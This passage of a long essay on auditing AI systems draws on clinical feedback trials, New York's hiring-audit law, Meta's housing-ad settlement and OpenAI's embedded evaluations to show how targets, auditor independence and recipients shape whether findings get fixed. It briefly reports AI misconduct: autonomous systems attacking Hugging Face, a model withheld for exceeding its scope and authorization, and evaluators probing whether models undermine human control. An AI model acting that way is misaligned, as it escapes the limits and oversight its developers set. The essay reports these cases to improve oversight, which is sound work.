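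To calculate such a benchmark, the researchers rank the doctors and select from the top until the selected doctors cover at least 10% of all patients. The benchmark is the combined result for those patients. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, the best doctor vaccinates 36 of 40 and the next best 48 of 60. Together they cover 100 patients and vaccinate 84 of them, so the benchmark is 84%. A doctor with only two patients could rank first by luck, so the ranking uses an adjusted rate, (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *x* is the number of patients vaccinated and *n* is the number of patients. A doctor who vaccinates both of two patients is then ranked at 75% instead of 100%.

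*Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in England of a letter to general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 20% for their area. The letter came from the country's Chief Medical Officer and told each practice that it prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby. Over the next six months, the 791 practices that received it prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the 790 that did not, or about 73,000 fewer prescriptions. The effect was small, but the letter was very cheap. Because the letter also contained advice and carried the Chief Medical Officer's signature, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the comparison with other practices.

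Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested a blunter kind of feedback in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, a trial of 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Clinicians in the peer-comparison group received regular emails telling them whether they were a "top performer". Over 18 months, their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7%. The control group's rate also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, and the researchers estimated that peer comparison lowered the rate by a further 5.2 percentage points. Without a control group, someone might have credited the emails with the whole 16-point fall.

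None of these trials tested a top-peer benchmark against an average one, so the evidence for using top peers still comes mainly from Cochrane's meta-regression. The average showed no clear benefit there, probably in part because it reassures everyone who does better than average. If the average doctor arranges eye examinations for 60% of diabetic patients, a doctor who does so for 62% may be satisfied, even though 38% of their diabetic patients go without.

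Comparing people with an average may even make good performers worse. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbourhood's average. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more unless the message included a smiley face to show approval. Hallsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by writing only to the heaviest prescribers.

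An average across AI developers would be even less useful, because there are so few of them. Suppose five companies' chatbots refuse 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of fraudulent requests in Welsh. The average is 54%, so our company, at 55%, can truthfully call itself better than average while its chatbot writes 45% of the emails that fraudsters ask for.

The company's own result in English is probably a better comparator. It comes from the same product and the same kind of request, so nobody at the company can object that a rival has different customers. It also suggests that 98% is attainable in Welsh, although the model may have seen far less Welsh in training. The best rival's result can also suggest what is attainable if both companies took the same test. But the best available result can still be dangerous. If every company's model gives useful help with a weapon in 10% of attempts, matching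 the best doesn't justify releasing a model, and the auditor needs a fixed standard based on the harm.

### Setting a target and a date

The clinical evidence on targets is too limited to show that a developer will improve more if it has one. The better reason to set a target is that, without one, nobody can establish that the developer has fallen short.

The auditor should be able to explain where the number comes from. Suppose the company and the auditor agree to tolerate at most 50 fraudulent Welsh emails a month. If the chatbot gets 1,000 requests for such emails a month, it has to refuse at least 95% of them. The English result suggests this is achievable. The deadline should leave enough time for the repair, and an interim target helps if the repair will take long.

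A target also needs a pass rule that accounts for chance. If the chatbot really refuses 93% of Welsh requests, it will refuse at least 95 in a random sample of 100 about 29% of the time. If it refuses 95%, it will miss the target about 38% of the time. The auditor can reduce both kinds of error with a larger sample, and should settle the sample size and the pass rule before anyone sees the results.

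The wording matters as much as the number. Under ASB 018, the DNA auditing standard that Jin and colleagues studied, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software according to the failures they find. But its requirements use words such as "address" and "consider", so a laboratory can meet them with little or no testing. Jin and colleagues judged that all five audits could count as compliant, yet none set such a restriction. Limits on use can matter in court. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. An AI auditor could similarly write that the company must switch off a feature in Welsh until it passes the audit's test in that language, which is clearer than asking the company to consider the risks.

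### New York's hiring law, which has no pass mark

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), requires measurement but sets no target. Employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor audit it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city implemented it in July 2023.

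The audit's central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

For software that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The table uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, only two racial groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
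|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.60 |
| White men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |

Women have an overall selection rate of 32% and men 38%, a ratio of 0.84. The ratio of Black to white applicants' selection rates is also 0.84. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and both ratios are above that. The problem appears only when the auditor combines race and sex, as the city's rules require. The ratio for Black women is 0.60.

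The law requires a fairly informative measurement, but it sets no minimum ratio, and the City of New York's guidance confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of the results. This employer can publish the 0.60, keep using the software and audit it again next year. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant might use the published ratio in a lawsuit.

Setting a pass mark is risky because an employer might try to reach it by adjusting scores according to race or sex, which US federal law forbids. But the city could have required something milder, such as an investigation of any ratio below 0.8 and a dated plan to remove any part of the test that causes the gap but doesn't predict job performance.

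Few employers seem to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance*, students checked 391 employers and found 18 reports. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report may mean that an employer broke the law, that it judged its software exempt, or that it doesn't use any such software. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

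The city has done little to find out which explanation is right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of them. Better enforcement should lead to more published ratios, but it won't oblige the employer in the table to do anything about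 its ratio of 0.60.

### Meta's settlement, which set limits and dates

In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that algorithms at Meta, the owner of Facebook, showed housing advertisements to some groups more than others, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Meta denied wrongdoing but had already negotiated a settlement, which the department filed alongside its complaint. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" for housing advertisements. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so any real pressure had to come from the rest of the agreement.

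Variance here means the gap between the people who could have seen an advertisement and the people who did. For sex, the formula is:

variance = ½ × (|*e*<sub>men</sub> − *d*<sub>men</sub>| + |*e*<sub>women</sub> − *d*<sub>women</sub>|)

In this formula, *e* is a group's expected share of the times the advertisement appears, and *d* is its actual share. If men and women should each get 50%, but men get 60% and women get 40%, the variance is 10%. This is the share of showings that Meta would have to move from men to women to close the gap. The formula for race works the same way, with four groups that Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes.

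The targets set the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10%, and a lower share that had to stay within 5%. They rose in stages, with the full targets due by 31 December 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The table covers advertisements that appeared more than 1,000 times. The results come from Guidehouse's two reports titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

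| Variance limit | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Full target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed it and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Meta sent Guidehouse a report every four months. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would meet the target in the next period. Two misses in a row would open a dispute procedure that could end in court. New York's hiring law contains nothing comparable.

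Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's figures exactly, but they used totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test advertisements, so it had little means of checking those totals. They ran their own tests, placing the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Across 18 such pairs, the variance by race was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was mostly small to begin with. These tests are better evidence that Meta changed how it delivers advertisements than Guidehouse's reports are.

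Imana and colleagues also found evidence that the binding targets may have made the system more effective. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. The researchers ran an advertisement for a hair product that they predicted Meta would show mainly to Black women. Without the system, 60–65% of its showings went to Black users. With the housing label, the figure was 43–44%, close to the expected share. With the job or credit label, it was 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The company and the advertisement were the same, but the system changed delivery much less where no court could enforce a target. The comparison covers one advertisement and three audiences, so it is only suggestive.

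The agreement and the court's oversight of it ended on 27 June 2026, and nothing in the text requires Meta to keep the system running after that. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only two reworded sentences on Meta's page about these categories of advertisement between 28 June and 1 August. That doesn't show whether the system still runs, or how strictly. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired advertisements, which they can do without Meta's cooperation. An auditor drafting a similar agreement should schedule at least one test for after the last deadline.

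### Whether targets get gamed or set too low

A common objection to numeric targets is that companies will meet the number without solving the problem. Imana and colleagues, for example, found three ways to meet the targets in Meta's settlement without giving more people access to housing advertisements.

The settlement counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance would be zero.

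The 81% target for race also gives a small advertisement the same weight as a huge one, and it lets Meta leave out 19% of advertisements. Using a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta left out the largest 19%, the limit would not apply to about 79% of all showings. Housing advertisements may have a different spread of sizes, and the estimate shows what the target allowed, not what Meta did.

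Finally, Meta could close a gap by showing the advertisement less to the favoured group, without showing it more to anyone else. In the paired tests, the system did reduce the number of people who saw an advertisement, by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%.

To fix these serious faults, Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of showings, setting separate targets for large and small advertisements, and guarding against a fall in the total. They also showed that the loss of reach was avoidable. When they split a $20 budget equally between four groups, the advertisement generally reached more people in every group than it did for the same money under Meta's system. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that a target should not depend on past delivery. Meta's target did, because the company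 calculated each group's expected share from the advertisements people had already been seeing.

An auditor can look for similar loopholes before agreeing to a target. The Welsh chatbot could refuse 95% of fraudulent requests by refusing almost everything in Welsh, which would leave honest Welsh speakers worse off. The target therefore needs a second requirement, such as that the chatbot must still answer 97% of harmless Welsh requests. It also helps to ask someone outside the negotiation to spend a day trying to meet the target in the easiest and least useful way.

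A target can also be too easy. A developer usually knows more than the auditor about what its system can do, and has reason to propose a number it can already reach. The settlement addressed this partly by requiring Meta to share its test results with the Justice Department every month while they negotiated. Meta still beat all its first targets comfortably. But every full target was higher than Meta's result in the first period, so Meta had to improve to meet them. By mid-2024 it was beating those too, by between 3.4 and 7.8 percentage points in the table, and the targets had not risen again.

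If the auditor raises the target whenever the developer beats it, the developer has a reason to hold back, because every good result makes the next period harder. A schedule of rising targets agreed at the start avoids this. If the schedule turns out to be too easy, the auditor can correct it when the agreement comes up for renewal, provided that the agreement has a renewal date and someone has the power to insist on new terms.

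## Choosing who delivers the findings and who receives them

In our example, someone now has to present the Welsh result, the target of 95 refusals in 100 and the 1 March deadline to the company. The safeguards team would probably listen more to a senior engineer it already respects than to a stranger. But customers and regulators have more reason to believe the stranger, who doesn't depend on the company for a salary or a promotion.

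### Why colleagues persuade and outsiders are believed

Cochrane's evidence for local champions came from comparing different trials, but trials of respected colleagues provide more direct support. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) combined 24 randomised trials in which clinicians respected by their peers promoted recommended practice. Compliance rose by a median of 10.8 percentage points (interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6). These clinicians often taught and gave talks as well, so an auditor who changes only who delivers the findings may not get the same gain.

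A colleague probably has several advantages in delivering the findings. If the safeguards team objects that the evaluator's Welsh requests were unrealistic, an engineer who knows how customers use the chatbot can tell whether the objection is fair. The engineer also knows who maintains the filter and will still be there next week to ask what has happened.

AI companies seem to have people with this kind of influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and reshaping them. Such a researcher's support would help an auditor. But someone with that much standing may also own shares in the company or have friends on the team that built the faulty part.

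Independence helps earlier, by making the finding more likely to be true and complete. An evaluator who fears losing next year's contract has a reason to choose easier Welsh requests, or to describe 55 refusals in 100 as "broadly encouraging". Even if the evaluator resists, outsiders can't easily tell. An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who can edit the report and who can end the work. A field experiment in India changed two of these and added a check on the auditors' honesty.

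### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

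Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The false reports therefore came largely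 from the incentives, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would probably not have been enough to stop them.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one. The difference was modest, about 0.21 standard deviations, and came mainly from the worst polluters. This is probably because the reports went to a regulator that could close a factory and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports might have changed very little if the regulator had lacked that power.

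The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show what central payment or random assignment would achieve alone. This matters for AI, where people may be tempted to adopt only the cheapest part. Random assignment is also harder in AI because there are few frontier developers, and the few qualified evaluators specialise in different risks. A central fund is easier to set up. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size, and a public body could use it to hire the evaluators.

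Back-checks should also work well in AI audits. A second evaluator could send the chatbot a new set of Welsh requests in a random fifth of audits. An evaluator who conducts ten audits a year would then have an 89% chance of at least one back-check (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The developer would need to keep a copy of the exact model and filters that the first evaluator tested, since otherwise it could blame any disagreement on an update.

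Using government evaluators removes the fee but not every source of pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators in that position may have a political reason to please a developer even if they have no commercial one.

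### Getting a report to someone who will read it

An honest report is useless if it goes to an inbox that nobody reads. Computer-security researchers often face this problem when they scan the internet, find thousands of insecure systems and struggle to find out whom to tell. They can also contact a random selection of the owners and scan again later to see who has made repairs, so their experiments come closer than the clinical trials to measuring what an AI auditor wants to know.

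Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, studied more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent reports to generic email addresses, the contacts listed in domain registrations, hosting companies and intermediaries such as national emergency teams for computer security. Of the 35,832 reports, only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone. When a website's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the websites were still vulnerable, only slightly fewer than in the control group.

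The overall success of a campaign like this is roughly:

share of reports leading to a repair = share read × share of readers who make the repair

With these figures, the repair rate is 5.8% × 40%, or about 2.3%. It would have risen to only 5.8% if every reader had made the repair, but to 40% if every owner had read the report and responded at the same rate. The 40% figure is optimistic because people who open security reports are probably more conscientious than people who don't, and some readers would have made the repair anyway. Still, finding the right reader was clearly the larger problem.

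*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared different recipients and levels of detail in notifications to thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet. Writing directly to the network's registered contact, with the full details in the message, worked best. An additional 11% of contacts took action compared with the control group. Going through national emergency teams worked less well, as did sending a short message with a link to the details. Most contacts still did nothing, and those who acted often repaired only some of their systems.

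The evidence on whether the sender matters is mixed. For *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (2016), Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues sent notices about infected websites from an individual researcher, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. They found that detailed notices increased the rate of repair, but found no evidence that a more reputable sender did.

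A later experiment found much larger differences. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) contacted website owners whose sites had a privacy fault that could expose them to legal liability. Of the owners who were sent a letter about legal compliance by a legal research group, 76.3% fixed the fault, compared with 33.9% of those who were sent an email about privacy by computer scientists and 9.2% of those who received nothing. The letter and the email differed in medium, sender and argument, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the sender. Perhaps a lawyer's name matters when it makes the legal risk seem real, while a famous laboratory's name adds little to a notice that is already clear and detailed.

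AI developers are much easier to find than the owners of neglected websites. But at a developer with thousands of staff, a report sent to a general safety address may still not reach anyone who can fix the problem. The evaluator should send the Welsh result to a named person responsible for the filter, with examples of the requests that got through. This will probably do more to get the filter fixed than a link to a 90-page report.

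### Splitting the measuring from the persuading

An auditor can try to get both advantages by dividing the work between two people, so that neither has to be both popular inside the company and convincing to the public. An independent evaluator chooses the Welsh requests, runs the test and writes up the result. A respected engineer at the company then presents it to the safeguards team, answers practical questions and keeps asking about progress.

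The engineer may soften the message. After two meetings, "45 of 100 fraudulent requests succeeded" may become "some room for improvement in smaller languages". To prevent this, the evaluator should send the original report directly to the people who decide on the release. The engineer can add comments but shouldn't be able to change the text. It would also help if the evaluator attended the first meeting, so the team could question the method and the engineer wouldn't have to defend someone else's work.

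The champion shouldn't be responsible for the faulty filter, and needs time for the job. They may also need protection. Internal auditors can face retaliation, as Birhane and colleagues noted, and a champion who keeps reminding a manager about an expensive repair could easily face it too.

Neither the clinical trials nor the Gujarat experiment tested this division of labour. The Gujarat result shows that auditors can help to reduce pollution without a champion, but a powerful regulator backed them. A champion is likely to matter more in a voluntary audit, where the company can ignore the report. If senior managers have already decided against the fix, though, a champion may achieve nothing and become less popular. Since the arrangement takes little effort, it seems worth trying wherever the company has someone suitable and willing.

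### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators nearly combine the two roles in one person. They work for an outside organisation but spend weeks or months with a developer's staff, so they can learn how the company works and whom to talk to.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants.

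The three groups have different assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine people's control over them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

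Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has the arrangement most like clinical feedback. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's findings may well be more likely to lead to fixes than an outsider's report, but they would reassure a sceptical customer less.

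Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms closer to those of an audit. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Compared with the Gujarat system, this arrangement removes the fee but still lets the developer choose its assessor, and nobody has announced any back-checks.

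The terms give less access than an employee would have, and Transluce states that its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer might therefore say nothing, and the audit would miss useful information, because engineers often know which failures the official tests miss and which manager could get them fixed.

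OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and included some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

#### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during discussions. OpenAI's chief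 financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, the group argued that Apollo got less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to assess the claims it was meant to examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already judged the pilot's terms below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

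OpenAI's announcement offered "selected" models, checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and training data for the first stage. "Selected" is vague enough that both sides could feel misled, and talks were still going on when the dispute became public. But Apollo's four questions cover training, testing and use inside the company, and access to one part of one model's training isn't enough to answer them all. If the access stays that narrow, Apollo should report that it couldn't assess some of the questions. It can do so because OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

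A better agreement would, before anyone announces it, list the models, training stages, records and staff the evaluator may access. It should also specify which conclusions the evaluator will withhold if the company doesn't provide some of that access. Otherwise the company can advertise a broader assessment than it allows.

#### The dispute over reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The concern is legitimate, since an embedded evaluator may see a company's source code and training methods, but it is also a convenient excuse for removing an embarrassing result.

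In September, OpenAI set out its public position in seven principles for assessors, which include allowing time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

The November agreements are more specific. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of its terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. As in Anthropic's plan, OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

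Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone who could order a fix can therefore still learn about a problem that is redacted from the public report. Whether the public should see such findings is a separate decision, but every agreement that permits redactions should also require the full findings to be sent privately to someone with that authority.

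### Who has to receive the finding

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a clear procedure for taking problems to more senior people. An auditor with a serious finding needs to know how to reach the team that owns the faulty component, the person who can delay a release, and the board.

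Usually only the team that owns a component can repair it. For the Welsh chatbot, this is the team that maintains the filter. It can find out why the filter misses fraudulent requests, change it and check that honest Welsh speakers can still use the chatbot. It should receive all the technical detail and have a chance to point out mistakes in the findings. But it may not have the authority to postpone other work, borrow a Welsh-speaking engineer or delay a launch. If it is unclear which of two teams owns a problem, the auditor should ask the company to name one owner before discussing solutions.

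The person who can delay a release can give the repair priority. If this person decides that the chatbot won't launch in Welsh until it passes the test, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to help the filter team. For a product already in use, the person with this power is whoever can switch off a feature or restrict access to it. This person needs a short account of the failure, the agreed target and the likely harm if the company goes ahead without the repair.

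A poor safety result can stop even a prominent release. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned launch of a new Astra model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI made that decision itself, by its own standard. An outside evaluator who finds a similar problem can't stop the release, so they need to be able to report it directly to the person who can.

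Most directors wouldn't know how to repair a filter, but the board can ask the chief executive why a serious problem remains, approve money for the repair, or replace managers who keep ignoring such problems. Some boards can also intervene directly. Under OpenAI's *An Update on Our Safety & Security Practices* (2024), the Safety and Security Committee and the full board can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. In Transluce's pilot, disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and this committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that isn't enough.

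A board that receives every finding will soon stop reading them. The Welsh result should probably reach the board only if the company misses the deadline or an executive decides to launch without a fix. Evidence that a model helps with a dangerous weapon should go to the board and the technical team immediately. The auditor also needs a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive, who may have chosen to accept the risk.

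The board could also hire the auditor. Since 2002, US law has made the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the company's financial auditor. An AI developer could give a board committee the same job. This is weaker than the central fund in Gujarat, because the company would still pay the auditor and directors may care about the share price as much as managers do. But a manager whose product failed the audit would no longer decide whether to rehire the auditor.

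The company and the auditor should name all these recipients in their agreement before testing starts, because once a bad result arrives, the company has a reason to send it to someone who can do little about it.

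## Writing recommendations and agreeing an action plan

The right person can receive an honest finding and still not know what to do about it. Suppose the evaluator in our example had summed up the Welsh result like this: "Safeguards appear less robust in some lower-resource languages. The developer should consider strengthening its approach to multilingual safety."

This is accurate, but the filter team can't tell from it which language failed, how badly, or when they will have done enough. The company could hold one meeting about multilingual safety and truthfully say it had considered the matter.

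### Rewriting a vague finding

The table gives the same finding in a form that the team could act on.

| Part | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The chatbot refused 55 of 100 requests in Welsh for fraudulent bank emails, and 98 of 100 in English. |
| How to reproduce it | The annex contains all 200 requests and replies, the model version, the settings, and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. |
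| Severity | About 450 fraudulent emails a month, using the company's figure of 1,000 such requests in Welsh. |
| Likely cause | The filter alone caught 10 of the Welsh requests and 85 of the English ones. The model alone refused 50 and 90. The filter is probably the main problem. |
| Change requested | Refuse at least 95% of these requests in Welsh, and still answer at least 97% of harmless Welsh requests. |
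| Owner | The manager of the filter team, by name. |
| Deadline | 1 March. If the chatbot fails the test, the company switches off email drafting in Welsh until it passes. |
| Test of completion | Another evaluator sends 1,000 new fraudulent requests and 1,000 new harmless ones in Welsh. The chatbot must refuse at least 950 of the first set and answer at least 970 of the second. |

Engineers will want to see the failure for themselves. If they can rerun the requests in an afternoon and get much the same result, they have less reason to dispute the method. The evaluator should also state how many times each request was sent, because a chatbot may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

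The evaluator should label the suggested cause as a hypothesis, because testing the filter and the model separately shows where the requests got through but not why. The team might discover that the filter checks an English translation of each message, and that the software translates informal Welsh badly. In that case, following an instruction to "retrain the filter" would have wasted several weeks.

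If the test used 1,000 fraudulent requests instead of 100, a chatbot with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass the first half less than 1% of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 95% would still pass only about half the time, so the team should aim a little higher. At 96.5%, it would pass about 99% of the time.

A full recommendation takes longer to write than two vague sentences, so an evaluator with 40 findings may not have time to write one for each. The evaluator would do better to write full recommendations for the five most serious problems and list the rest briefly than to write 40 that nobody can use.

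### From a recommendation to a plan

The evaluator can specify the result that the chatbot has to reach, but the company knows more about how to reach it. The company should therefore write the action plan, which could be as short as this:

| Action | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 2,000 fraudulent and harmless requests in Welsh | Data lead | 25 January |
| Retrain the filter and test it on requests kept out of the training | Filter engineer | 15 February |
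| Decide whether to switch off Welsh email drafting on 1 March | Head of product | 22 February |

Each line names something a person can do. "Refuse 95% of fraudulent requests" would not belong in this table, because nobody can achieve it simply by deciding to.

Psychologists also recommend writing plans in an "if–then" form, which links a specific situation to a specific action. The filter engineer might write, "If the retrained filter still misses more than a fifth of the Welsh requests on 15 February, then I will add a translation step that week." The engineer has then already decided what to do if the first attempt fails and the deadline is close.

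The company and the evaluator should discuss the plan before either signs it. The evaluator may notice that nobody named in the plan speaks Welsh, and the company may know that the only engineer who understands the filter is on leave until February.

### The worksheets that half the doctors ignored

Trials of action plans have had mixed results. In *Feedback GAP*, Ivers, Tu and colleagues (2013) tested whether a planning worksheet would make feedback more effective for family doctors in Ontario. They randomly divided 14 clinics into two groups. Every six months for two years, doctors in both groups received a report that compared their care of patients with diabetes or heart disease to that of the best 10% of participating doctors. The 22 doctors in one group also received a one-page worksheet for setting goals and writing if–then plans, while the 31 in the other group did not.

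After two years, patients' average blood pressure was 128/72 in the worksheet group and 128/73 in the other. Cholesterol was also almost the same in both groups. Long-term blood sugar was slightly lower in the worksheet group, but this may have been due to chance because it was one of many secondary measures.

Only 10 of the 22 doctors filled in the worksheet, and only five did so more than once. Half of the goals they wrote were outcomes they hoped for instead of actions they would take. In interviews, doctors described practical obstacles. Many clinics had nobody responsible for searching the records for patients who needed another appointment, and the reports gave only overall percentages, without naming the patients. Some also thought the targets were too aggressive.

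A plan that nobody fills in can't work, and the arithmetic shows how a plan that few people fill in can look useless even if it helps them:

average effect = share who fill in the plan × effect on those who do

If 10 of 22 doctors fill in the worksheet and improve by 10 points, and it does nothing for the doctors who ignore it, the average gain across the group is only about 4.5 points. Ivers and colleagues also scored each patient's care out of 100, based on whether the patient had received the recommended tests and prescriptions. They estimated that the worksheet raised this score by 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.9. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it can't rule out a fairly large one among the doctors who used the worksheet.

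During the trial, the doctors' professional college changed the form for claiming education credits, which also weakened the comparison. The new form asked doctors in both groups to make a decision about their practice and plan how to carry it out. About half the doctors in each group returned at least one form, so many doctors without the worksheet still had some encouragement to plan.

### Better reports that made no difference

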